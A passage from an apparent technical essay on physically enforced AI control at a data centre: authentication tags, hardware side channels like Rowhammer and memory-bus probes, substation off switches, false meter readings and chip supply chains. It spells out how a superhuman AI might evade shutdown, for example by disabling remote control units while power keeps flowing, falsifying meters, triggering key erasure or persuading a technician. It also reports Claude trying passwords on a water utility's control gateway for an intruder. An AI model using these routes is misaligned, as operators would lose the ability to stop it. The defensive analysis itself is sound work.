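Generating and delivering the keys is harder than storing them. They have to come from a physically random source, because if software expands them from a short seed, someone with enough computing power can try every seed. They also have to reach the site by a route, such as a courier with a sealed device, that does not depend on conditional cryptography. Sending them over an ordinary encrypted connection would make the scheme only as secure as that connection.

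Using a key twice lets an attacker recover it. Two messages with the same a and b give t₁ − t₂ = a·(m₁ − m₂), from which the attacker can calculate a and then b. Restoring the checking computer from an old backup could bring used keys back, so the proof of its software must also cover crashes and restarts.

With one-time tags, the checking software also has to hold the same secret keys as the sender. An attacker who reads the site's memory can therefore forge authorisations from both parties until the stored keys run out. This makes theft of keys from the chip a more serious threat than it is with public-key signatures, where nothing in the site's memory helps an attacker sign. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring both a one-time tag and a hash-based signature from each party. An outside attacker would then have to steal the shared keys and also either break the signature scheme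 or steal the private keys.

### Testing a claim of unbreakability

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a defence much like the site's. A separate module checks every command from an AI before any machinery acts on it, and digital signatures protect the module and its rules from tampering. The attacker in their model has "infinite intelligence" and knows the full design. They conclude that it still cannot break the mechanism. They reason that the only way to break a cryptographic system is to try every key, and calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take eight billion 128-core processors about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

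The HAWK result is a counterexample to the premise, since the model discovered a hidden symmetry that led to a faster attack than any previously known. Wang and colleagues list RSA and ECDSA among suitable signature schemes, but Shor's algorithm would break both on a large quantum computer.

Their formal proof uses three statements about cryptography, which they call axiomatic theorems. The first is that each public key matches exactly one private key. This is a theorem for ECDSA, but it offers no protection against an attacker with unlimited computation, who could find the private key by trying every possible key.

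The second is that checking a signature reverses the signing and recovers the original data. This is a theorem for the basic form of RSA, but it doesn't hold for ECDSA, where the check only accepts or rejects the signature.

The third is that two different inputs never have the same fingerprint. As written, this is false for any fingerprint of fixed length, because there are more possible inputs than fingerprints. Wang and colleagues reply that a chance match is astronomically unlikely, but an attacker would search for one deliberately. We can only conjecture that nobody can find a match in practice, and similar conjectures have been wrong before. The slides *Modeling the security of cryptography* mention the Flame malware, which forged code signatures by exploiting weaknesses in MD5, an older fingerprint function.

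None of the three statements rules out forgery by someone without the private key. The proof treats the signature on the loaded module as a real signature on the real module, and concludes from this that the loaded module is the real one. It does not cover an attacker who produces a valid signature in some other way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their guarantee depends on "well-established cryptographic assumptions", but an infinitely intelligent attacker is the one most likely to overturn those assumptions.

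Unlimited intelligence and unlimited computation are different threats. An infinitely intelligent attacker with ordinary computers would know the best method for every problem, but it could forge signatures only if a fast way to do so exists, and nobody knows whether one does. An attacker with unlimited computation needs no insight, since it can try every private key until one fits the public key. One-time tags resist both attackers, provided that the keys stay secret.

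Wang and colleagues could therefore remove the mathematical condition by replacing their signatures with one-time tags. Their guarantee would still depend on the assumption that the AI can attack only through software and networks. They use this assumption to conclude that an attacker cannot extract a private key from the chip that stores it.

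## Securing the chip as a physical object

An attacker with a stolen key could sign for its own programs, however good the cryptography. Claim 3 is that the chip behaves as designed and keeps its keys secret. A proof about software cannot establish this alone, because it describes the chip as a machine with registers, memory and a list of instructions, and leaves out some physical effects of the transistors and wires.

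### Cancelled work that leaves traces

A processor is much faster than its main memory. When its next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, it guesses which way the program will go and continues, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor cancels the work and restores the program's visible state. As *SoK* (2021) explains, it does not restore the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose the cancelled work read a secret digit, 7, and then fetched page 7 of ten. Page 7 is now in the cache, so another program that times how long it takes to read each of the ten pages can work out the digit from which one loads fastest.

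*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that Intel, AMD and ARM processors in billions of devices can be affected by work they have cancelled. Security arguments had relied on the assumption that cancelled work has no effect. Operating systems depended on this assumption to keep processes separate, as did several methods of confining untrusted code.

Google had to respond because its Chrome browser runs code from every website a user visits. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019) concluded that these leaks come from the techniques that make processors fast, rather than from mere bugs, and knew of no complete software fix. Untrusted code could read all the memory of its own process, so Google began relying on separate processes, rather than programming languages, to protect memory. Researchers have since proposed changes to the processors themselves, but Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala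 (2026) write in *Granite* that none of these defences has a verified circuit-level implementation.

This affects the example site's management computer, where the scheduler and the checking program share a processor. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, so an attacker who hijacks the scheduler might still use timing to work out the checking program's one-time keys. Giving the checking program and its keys their own small processor would be safer.

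### Memory that changes when a program reads its neighbour

Main memory stores each binary digit as a small electric charge, in rows. Every access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The memory refreshes its charges many times a second, but a program that accesses one row often enough between refreshes can flip digits in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to change. Researchers call this Rowhammer. Proofs like seL4's integrity theorem assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer makes this assumption false, so a valid proof no longer protects the real machine.

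*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to GPUs. The researchers flipped eight bits on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, but none on an RTX 3080 in a laptop or an A100 in the cloud. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so the memory can repair small errors.

A simple error-correcting code shows how far this helps. Suppose the memory stores every digit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000. One flip gives 1000, and a majority vote restores the 0. Two flips give 1100, which is a tie, so the memory can only report an error. Three flips give 1110, which the memory wrongly reads as 1. Real codes use far fewer extra digits, but the common ones have the same limits.

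*GPUThor* (2026) reports the first successful attacks on GPUs with error correction switched on. The attacks accessed the memory next to their target more intensively than earlier attacks had, and produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips across four models of Nvidia card. These included double and triple flips that the error-correcting code could not correct. An attacker could use them to crash a card or gain extra privileges on it.

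The attacker needs only to run a program on the GPU, as any customer of the example site can. The vulnerable cards use GDDR memory, whereas the A100 and many other data-centre accelerators use a different type, which is somewhat reassuring. The patterns tried in 2025 did not flip digits on the A100, but other patterns might.

### Probes on the memory bus

An enclave is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes how Intel, AMD and Nvidia have extended the idea to entire virtual machines and GPUs. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to main memory.

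In October 2025 researchers showed that this encryption was not enough. They placed a probe between the memory and the rest of a server and recorded everything that passed. According to The Hacker News (2025), their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. SC Media identifies the weakness as deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. If a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees only two scrambled values and can read every answer after learning what one of them means.

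The researchers used such patterns to recover cryptographic keys, including some of the attestation keys that a chip uses to prove to outsiders that it is running a genuine enclave. With a stolen attestation key, they could run AI jobs on unprotected Nvidia GPUs while making it appear that the protections were on. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. According to SecurityWeek, those worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and therefore on the latest enclaves.

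Users of enclaves had assumed that someone watching encrypted memory would learn nothing useful, or that watching it would cost too much. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel doesn't plan one either. AMD's position is consistent with its published attacker model, but the example site cannot use that model, because an AI that cannot install a probe itself could persuade a technician to do it.

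### Proofs about signals on wires

Hardware security modules are small, single-purpose computers that hold a key and use it on request without releasing it. Researchers at MIT have built modules with proofs that cover both the software and the circuit it runs on.

*Notary* (Athalye, Belay and colleagues, 2019) lets a user approve transactions, such as Bitcoin payments, on a separate device with its own screen and buttons. Several untrusted programs take turns running on one of the device's chips. The core of its operating system runs on a second chip, connected to the first only by a serial link and a reset wire, so a Rowhammer attack on the first chip can't reach the second.

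The untrusted programs still share a chip, so each must leave nothing behind for the next. Notary's start-up code clears the chip, because a reset alone may leave the contents of registers intact and some memory retains data for minutes without power. The team proved from the circuit design and the code that no internal state survives the clearing. The proof assumes that the gates (the basic switching elements of a circuit) behave digitally again once the reset signal arrives, even if an attacker has just been disturbing them.

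Clearing a chip between programs does not show that a program keeps its secrets while it runs. As with seL4, a proof of correctness doesn't show this either. In 2022 the MIT group introduced a stronger definition, information-preserving refinement, and a system called Knox for proving it. In simplified form, a device meets the definition if this is true:

*There is an emulator that can only ask the specification questions, yet nobody at the wires can tell it apart from the real device.*

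Suppose a signing device takes one clock cycle longer when the last digit of its key is 1. The emulator can obtain signatures but not the key, so it cannot determine whether to add the delay. The proof fails because no emulator can match the device for both kinds of key. If an emulator does exist, the device's signals reveal nothing beyond the answers the specification allows, because they could all be produced from those answers without the key. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, verified the complete hardware and software of three devices this way.

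Knox compared the specification directly with the circuit, but the two differed too much for this to work on devices that use public-key cryptography. Its successor, Parfait, makes the comparison in smaller steps, from the specification through source code and machine-level instructions to the circuit. The table gives the sizes of two Parfait devices, in lines, as reported by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*.

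| | Signing device | Password device |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40 | 30 |
| Software | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Circuit description | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Proof about the application | 500 | 200 |
| Proof about the circuit (shared) | 310 | 310 |
| Time for a computer to check the circuit | 80 hours | 6 minutes |

These proofs are far shorter than seL4's 200,000 lines, partly because automatic solvers did most of the proving and the team reused a verified cryptography library. After finishing the signing device, the team wrote and verified the password application in two hours. Moving both applications to another processor took two more hours.

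The devices are slow. The signing device produces 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial products. The example site needs about 17 renewals a second from each party, so each party would need 16 of these devices to sign them individually. Alternatively, each party could sign one list covering many accelerators. The device also uses ECDSA, which a large quantum computer could break. The site's one-time tags need only a multiplication and an addition, so a module that checks them should be easier to verify.

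The proof covers every digital signal an attacker could send or read, at every clock cycle. It leaves out radio emission, temperature, power consumption and all physical attacks. It also relies on the correctness of the specification, the solvers, two compilers and a pen-and-paper argument that joins the separate machine-checked proofs. The method works only for simple processors. Athalye and colleagues write that extending it to high-performance processors like Intel's and AMD's would require new ideas.

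Lau and colleagues have made progress on both of these last problems. They proved that the timing of a processor with speculative execution depends only on information that a written contract allows it to reveal, such as memory addresses and the direction of branches. They combined this proof with a check that an encryption program keeps its secrets out of that information, to get a single machine-checked theorem about the program and the circuit together. The theorem rules out both known and undiscovered timing attacks.

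The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so a program that writes a secret to this register can reveal it through timing. The contract hadn't listed these writes, and the team couldn't finish the proof until they added them. The processor is still much simpler than a commercial one, with one thread and a small set of instructions. The proof relies on a trusted model of memory and again doesn't cover power consumption or physical access.

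None of these results comes close to covering an accelerator, but the site can use the approach that worked for software. A small verified module can hold the keys and make the decision, provided it controls something the accelerator can't run without, such as its clock signal or power.

### AI-written proofs about circuits

AI has also begun to reduce the effort of proving properties of circuits. In October 2026 the start-up Harmonic extended its AI prover, Aristotle, from mathematics to programs in C and to Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a fixed translator turns the design into Lean, the AI searches for a proof, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects each step. The system reports each property as proved, with its assumptions listed; refuted, with an example that engineers can run; or unresolved.

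At the chip company Tensordyne, Aristotle found errors that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles. Simulation can easily miss such errors for the same reason testers could miss the door lock's hidden counter. At the DIII-D fusion laboratory, Aristotle worked from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours it reproduced a plasma control algorithm, verified the safety of the C code and produced an equivalent Verilog version.

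The circuit properties Harmonic lists describe what a design does, such as never entering a forbidden state or always responding eventually. Proving them helps with the first half of claim 3, that the chip behaves as designed. Proving that keys stay secret requires comparing runs with different keys, as in Parfait and Granite. An AI prover could also work on such theorems, but the circuit description would still omit heat, radio emission and Rowhammer.

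### Detecting tampering and erasing keys

Designers can guard against physical attacks with the key-erasing sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. These would measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and follow a precise rule for when to warn other devices and when to erase the keys.

If an attacker cuts the power as the alarm goes off, keys can survive in memory for minutes. The module therefore needs enough stored energy to overwrite them, and a proof that the overwriting reaches every copy. Notary's experience with resets is relevant to that proof.

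The site claim still holds when a module erases its keys, because a module without keys can't accept authorisations and its accelerators stop within ten minutes. But Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could trigger the erasure. An AI that controlled the site's cooling could warm the building until every module erased its keys, and the site would be shut down until couriers delivered new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro still see an advantage in erasing the keys, because an attacker has less reason to attack if all they can get is a chip that doesn't work.

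If false alarms cause each of 10,000 modules to erase its keys just once a century, the site will lose about 100 sets of keys a year. The operator will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, and an attacker can add to the temptation by causing more alarms. The rule for changing the sensors' settings therefore needs as much protection as the keys.

### The argument from the laws of physics

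Advocates of provable safety often point out that no AI, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro write that compliant hardware could no more run a forbidden program than a perpetual motion machine could exist.

Rowhammer exploited charge leaking from memory cells, which the laws of physics allow, but the security proofs had used a simpler model in which reading one cell never affects another. Any proof about a chip relies on such a model of the physical laws, so an attacker can get around the proof without breaking those laws by finding a situation in which the model is wrong. The proof's value therefore depends on whether engineers can bound the model's errors, as Tegmark and Omohundro recognise.

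Engineers can already do this quite well for ordinary logic gates. Suppose a wire should carry 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, and each gate's output is within 0.05 volts of the correct level as long as its inputs are within 0.3 volts of theirs. If interference never shifts a wire's voltage by more than 0.2 volts, the next gate's input is off by at most 0.25 volts, so its output is again within 0.05. The errors therefore never build up, even across a chain of a billion gates.

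Errors in memory do build up, because every access to a neighbouring row can remove a little more charge. Let M be the amount of charge a cell can lose before its digit flips, L the most it loses by itself between refreshes, and δ the most it loses from one access nearby. After N accesses, the digit is safe if

L + Nδ < M.

For example, if M is 50% of the charge, L is 20% and δ is 0.001%, the cell can withstand just under 30,000 accesses. Memory that counted accesses and refreshed the cell in time would be safe against every access pattern, including any that only a superhuman AI would discover.

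Determining δ is difficult because it has to hold for the weakest of billions of cells, at the highest permitted temperature and after years of wear, and engineers can measure only a sample. *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* both tested the A6000, but *GPUHammer*'s results gave little idea of how many bit flips *GPUThor* would produce. A bound based on the worst attack known in 2025 would have been far too optimistic. A defensible bound would have to come from the physics of the cell, with a large safety margin.

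Designers can limit the damage from side channels in a similar way. Suppose an attacker's measurements while the module uses a key, including heat and radio emission, amount to at most λ bits of information. Each bit can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. The leak can therefore raise a one-time tag's forgery probability from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2^(λ−128), which is 2⁻¹⁰⁸ for a leak of 20 bits. Because each key authenticates only one message, leaks from different messages don't add up against the same key. Someone still has to show that λ is small, which depends on shielding and background noise, and that unused keys in storage leak nothing.

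All these bounds apply only within a certain range of temperature, voltage and radiation. It therefore seems more realistic to prove that tamper sensors will detect any departure from this range and erase the keys than to prove, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, that they will detect every physically possible attack. A temperature sensor could still miss a laser aimed at a single transistor a millimetre away, so the proof would need to cover the spacing of the sensors as well as their accuracy. Sensors are of little use against somebody who only listens, because a radio receiver in the next room barely changes the conditions inside the chip, so the defence against listening has to rest on the bound on λ.

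## Securing the power supply

Whatever the engineers overlook in their model of the chip, an accelerator cannot compute without electricity. Claim 4 relies on this. It combines two statements that need separate proofs:

*Operators can always cut the power to the accelerators.*

*No message can make grid equipment damage itself or divert supply.*

Grid security mostly aims to keep the electricity on. An AI seeking computing power will usually need the electricity on too, at least for the machines it controls, so its best attack on the example site's substation may be to disable the off switch and leave the supply alone. It could still damage equipment elsewhere, for instance to cut power to the people trying to stop it.

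The off switch has to sit between the accelerators and every source of electricity, including the backups. A switch at the substation would cut off only the grid supply. Data centres also have batteries for the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators for longer outages, and these would take over automatically and keep the accelerators running.

### How a substation works

Power lines carry electricity at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat. A transformer in the substation lowers the voltage for the site. Circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt very large currents, connect and disconnect the lines.

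A protective relay measures current and voltage, and if it detects a fault such as a short circuit, it signals a breaker to open within a fraction of a second. Modern relays are small computers, while older ones used coils and moving parts.

The people who operate power sites usually work remotely. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a typical unstaffed substation at a wind or solar farm. A device called a remote terminal unit sends readings to a distant control room and carries out the commands that come back. Maintenance engineers connect over the internet through a firewall.

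### What attackers have done to power grids

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected at least 27 substations belonging to three Ukrainian companies, causing what the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls the first publicly acknowledged power cut from a cyberattack. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training institute. Authenticated commands would have done little to prevent this, because the attackers worked through the operators' own computers. The companies restored power within hours (Lemos, 2016, *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack*), but staff had to go to the substations and switch to manual control (CCDCOE, *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*).

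A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyses the malware reportedly used, which could send commands to grid equipment without a human operator. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued, in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019), that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would be unprotected when engineers restored power, but that part of the attack failed.

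Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had already shown in 2007 that commands alone could destroy a large machine. Their test, called Aurora, used a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. A generator connected to the grid turns in step with the grid's alternating current. If a breaker disconnects it, it loses its load, speeds up and drifts out of step. If the breaker then closes again, the grid wrenches the heavy shaft back into step. The engineers sent commands through the generator's protective digital relay to open and close the breaker repeatedly, and the generator broke down after a few minutes.

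The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 is the most relevant to the site's off switch. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but carried on generating. The attackers had logged in to the remote terminal units with default passwords. They installed altered firmware on one model, which made it restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another. Operators could no longer control the substations remotely, but the electricity still flowed, which is the result an AI would want at a data centre it was using. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays.

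CERT Polska calculates that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers of a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, the attackers shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The plant's staff responded quickly enough to keep the heat on.

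AI has since made such attacks easier to prepare. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and switches. The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring tools but could read and rewrite a controller's program. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) lists the energy sector among the targets, along with a series of safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The agencies think the attackers were exploring and preparing. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the targeted device had played a key role in attacks on US water systems, which changed the water pressure in some towns.

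In January 2026 an intruder asked Anthropic's Claude to explore the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Although the intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment, Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the utility's control systems, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that the model contributed speed and knowledge but no new techniques.

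Planning an attack is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out complete attacks. Three succeeded in about 90% of attempts, and the strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%. The models only wrote plans, so these figures don't show how often the attacks would have worked on real equipment.

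A more ordinary attack can still do more damage. In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers put a small British power plant out of action for four days, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). Nobody has published how they did it or reported that they used AI.

Most of the weaknesses in Poland were elementary and should be fixed through grid security rules rather than mathematics. We can learn little from them about what a superhuman attacker could do to a well-run substation. But in both Ukraine and Poland, people on site were able to limit the damage, and the site's design should preserve that ability.

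### False readings

Operators who can't see a substation depend on its meters. An attacker who controls the meters could make running accelerators appear to have stopped, or trick the operators into damaging equipment.

Control rooms have a standard check for faulty meters. Let x be the list of quantities they want to know, such as the voltage and phase at each substation, and z the list of readings. In the usual simplified model,

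z = Hx + e,

where the table of numbers H describes how each reading depends on the true quantities, and e contains small measurement errors. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the mismatch, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if this is too large.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) how to defeat the check. The attacker picks any false change c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

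(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the same as before, so a check that accepted the honest readings will also accept the false ones. The attacker has to know H and be able to change the reading of every meter whose entry in Hc isn't zero. The site's attacker model assumes the attacker has read the design documents, so keeping H secret is not a defence.

Suppose three meters each measure the power flowing to the accelerators. The true value is 12 megawatts, and the attacker wants the operators to believe it is zero. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the three readings.

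| False meters | Readings (MW) | Average | Largest mismatch | Majority reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.1 | about 12 |
| One | 12.1, 11.9, 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | about 12 |
| Two | 12.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 | about 0 |
| Three | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | about 0 |

If one of the three meters gives a false reading, the majority reading is still correct. If two give false readings, the alarm still goes off, but the majority is wrong, and the readings look the same as they would if the accelerators were off and one meter were broken. If all three give false readings, the majority is wrong and the alarm doesn't go off.

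Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi proved a general version in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). Their proof covers systems that change over time according to known linear equations, where an attacker can make up to q sensors report anything. Operators can work out the true state only if any two possible states would give different true readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states gave different true readings on just 2q sensors, the attacker could make half of those sensors report the wrong state, and the data would fit both states equally well.

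Recovery is therefore possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors that could reveal the difference in question. A thousand accurate meters elsewhere on the grid don't help if only two measure the accelerators' supply and one of them gives false readings.

The operators can't use the theorem to work out how many sensors an attacker will control. At each Polish farm, the attackers used default passwords to disable every device of one type that they could reach. The site should therefore buy its meters from different makers and include at least one with no network connection, such as a dial that somebody reads in person.

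The site can also cut the power whenever the meters disagree. An ordinary grid operator would avoid this, but the site claim allows accelerators to stop unnecessarily. One accurate meter out of three then prevents the attacker from hiding a running machine, although a false reading from any meter can shut the site down.

### Rules that a relay can enforce

A relay needs only a few local measurements to protect a machine, so its rules can be short. One rule would have prevented the damage in the Aurora test:

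*The breaker never closes when the phase angle between its two sides exceeds 10 degrees.*

The phase angle measures how far out of step the two sides are, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of the alternating current. If both sides have voltage V and the angle is δ, the voltage across the open breaker can reach

2V sin(δ/2).

This is about 0.17V at 10 degrees and about 1.73V at 120 degrees, so closing at 120 degrees produces an initial current surge roughly ten times as large.

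A breaker takes time to close, and the angle can change in the meantime. Suppose it takes a tenth of a second. If the generator runs at 60.5 cycles per second and the grid at 60, the angle changes by 180 degrees a second, or 18 degrees before the contacts meet. A relay that checked only the angle at the moment of the command could obey its program and still break the rule. It should allow the breaker to close only if

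θ + ε + 360·s·T ≤ 10,

where θ is the measured angle in degrees, ε the largest possible measurement error, s the difference in frequency and T the closing time. With θ = 4, ε = 1, s = 0.05 and T = 0.1, the total is 6.8 and the breaker may close. With s = 0.5 it is 23, so the relay refuses. The proof also needs a limit on how much s can change in that tenth of a second, which depends on the weight of the machine and how suddenly its load can change.

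An attacker can still do damage while obeying this rule. Suppose the maker guarantees the breaker for 10,000 operations. An attacker who makes it open and close every ten seconds, always at a safe angle, will use these up in about 28 hours. The specification also needs a minimum delay between operations. Engineers have to think of each form of damage before they can prove that no message causes it.

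The relay's program must also be protected from tampering. Some of the remote terminal units in Poland could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had enabled this check, and a flaw would have let attackers bypass it anyway. A separate relay at the site, with no network port, could enforce the ten-degree rule. Engineers would wire it into the circuit that closes the breaker, so that a network command could close the breaker only when the rule was met.

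Similar rules can make it harder for an attacker to divert power. During a shortage, a control room disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. An attacker might edit the list of who gets disconnected so that a hospital loses power while a data centre keeps it. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls, so a relay at the data centre can detect a general shortage. If the relay disconnects the data centre whenever the frequency falls below, say, 59.5 cycles per second, editing the list won't keep the accelerators running. This doesn't work for a local shortage caused by one overloaded line, because the frequency stays normal. Separately, a fuse or current limit on the data centre's supply caps the electricity available for extra accelerators.

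### Controllers with a simple fallback

Some equipment needs more complicated control than a relay provides. A program that manages transformers and cooling might use a neural network or other software too complex to verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a way to use such software safely. The complex controller normally runs the equipment, and a small monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller before the equipment reaches a state from which the simple controller could not return it to safe operation.

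For example, suppose the oil in the site's transformer must never exceed 105°C. Under the heaviest possible load, it warms by at most 2 degrees a minute. The monitor reads the temperature every minute, with an error of at most 1 degree. The fallback is to open the breaker, after which the oil may warm by up to 1 more degree. The monitor should therefore open the breaker if the reading is above 101. If the reading is 101 or lower, the oil is at 102 or lower, so it can reach at most 104 by the next reading, and 105 if the monitor then opens the breaker. The same argument applies every minute, whatever the complex controller does.

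Bohrer and colleagues extended a proof of this kind down to machine code in *VeriPhy* (2018), for a small wheeled robot that had to avoid collisions. A transformer is in some ways an easier subject because it doesn't move around among unpredictable obstacles. But the proof depends on physical numbers such as the 2 degrees a minute, and a blocked cooling pipe could make that number wrong.

The fallback has to be safe in every situation where the monitor might use it. Cutting the power is a good fallback for the accelerators but would be a bad one for a hospital. Even at the site, the cooling pumps may need to keep running after the accelerators stop, because the equipment is still hot.

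### One-way links and mechanical trips

The operators need readings from the substation, but the equipment that sends them doesn't need to receive anything. A data diode provides a one-way link, with a light source at the substation end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no message can travel back, whatever it contains. Engineers have to check the hardware physically, because some components that emit light can also detect it. Ordinary network software waits for a reply to confirm that each message has arrived, so the substation has to use software that sends every reading several times instead.

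NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend one-way gateways, where appropriate, for copying records out of industrial systems. Such a gateway doesn't ensure that the readings are true, and it protects the substation only if there is no other way in. The attackers who stopped the Polish turbine got in through a private mobile network, a route that CERT Polska says nobody had previously seen attackers use for this purpose. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. The site would therefore have to show that no connection, including through mobile modems and maintenance laptops, leads into the protected equipment.

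The off switch needs an incoming signal, but that signal only has to be able to cut the power. Ordinary substation breakers use electricity from a battery to open, so an attacker who drained the battery could leave them stuck closed. The site can instead use a breaker that a steady current holds closed against a spring. If the current stops, the spring opens the breaker.

The wire carrying this current could run through hand-operated switches in the control room, the guards' office and the inspector's office, so that opening any of them would cut the power. No message can close a hand-operated switch, and the breaker could have a latch that somebody must reset in person, so an attacker couldn't turn the accelerators back on remotely. Because the site has backup supplies, the breaker would go after the point where the grid, batteries and generators join.

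With this arrangement, the first statement has a short proof. If somebody opens a switch, the current stops, the spring moves and the accelerators lose power. The proof assumes that no other wire bypasses the switch or the breaker, that a person can reach the switch, and that the breaker isn't stuck. A second breaker in series would reduce the risk from a stuck breaker. It should preferably be a different model, since two breakers of the same model and age may well stick for the same reason.

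Other mechanical devices protect machines without an outside signal. Many steam turbines have a weighted bolt in the shaft, held in place by a spring. The force pulling the bolt outwards grows with the square of the turbine's speed, so at 110% of normal speed the force is 1.21 times as strong as usual. Engineers choose the spring so that the bolt flies out at about this speed and hits a lever that shuts off the steam. Fuses melt and relief valves open for similarly simple reasons.

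An AI can't hack such a device over a network, but it may be able to cause damage the device wasn't designed to prevent. The turbine's bolt doesn't respond to a breaker that closes out of phase, and a fuse may melt too slowly to save the shaft. Springs also weaken and valves stick, so people have to keep testing them.

### Consequence-driven engineering

The closest existing practice is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It comes from Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test took place, and *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021), by Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman, describes it. The method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. An organisation first identifies the few events that would harm it most. It then maps the equipment and people involved, works out how an attacker would cause each event, and changes the design to make the event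 impossible or much less harmful. The changes are often physical, such as adding a mechanical trip or removing a remote connection.

At the example site, one such event would be accelerators that keep running after the operators order them to stop. Working backwards from this event, the engineers would find that an attacker could disable the remote terminal unit, falsify the meters, start the backup generators or close the breaker again. The hand-operated switches, the dial read in person and the manual reset would counter these attacks.

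This method is better suited to defending against a superhuman attacker than ordinary security is, because it doesn't depend on keeping the attacker out. But it doesn't produce a proof. People choose the events and imagine the attacks, so Schneier's law applies to their list. It also has no formal attacker model, and it doesn't show that a redesign closes every route to the same event. The site's engineers could use it to decide which rules are worth proving, then prove those rules separately.

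## Securing the factories that make the chips

Cutting the power stops an accelerator that breaks the rules, but somebody first has to notice, and a chip with a hidden change could report that all is well. The proofs about the site's chips describe a circuit design, whereas the supplier delivers sealed packages. Claim 5 says that the packages contain the designed circuit. To support it, and to make sure that no chips escape the site's controls, the operator needs evidence for three statements:

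*Every delivered chip matches its verified design.*

*The number of chips made equals the number recorded.*

*Nobody outside the plant can command its machines.*

### From design file to finished chip

Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog. Design software turns the description into a list of gates and connections, then places the gates and routes the wires. The result is a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. A mask shop copies the drawing onto masks, the patterned plates that the factory's machines use to print each layer onto a silicon wafer. The factory or another company then cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them.

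Few companies do all of this themselves, because factories are so expensive. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that by 2020 a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion up front. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, counts thousands of contributors to the supply chain, including design-software vendors, mask shops, equipment makers and shipping companies. Some equipment makers maintain their machines remotely, and attackers have already used vendors' accounts to enter factory systems.

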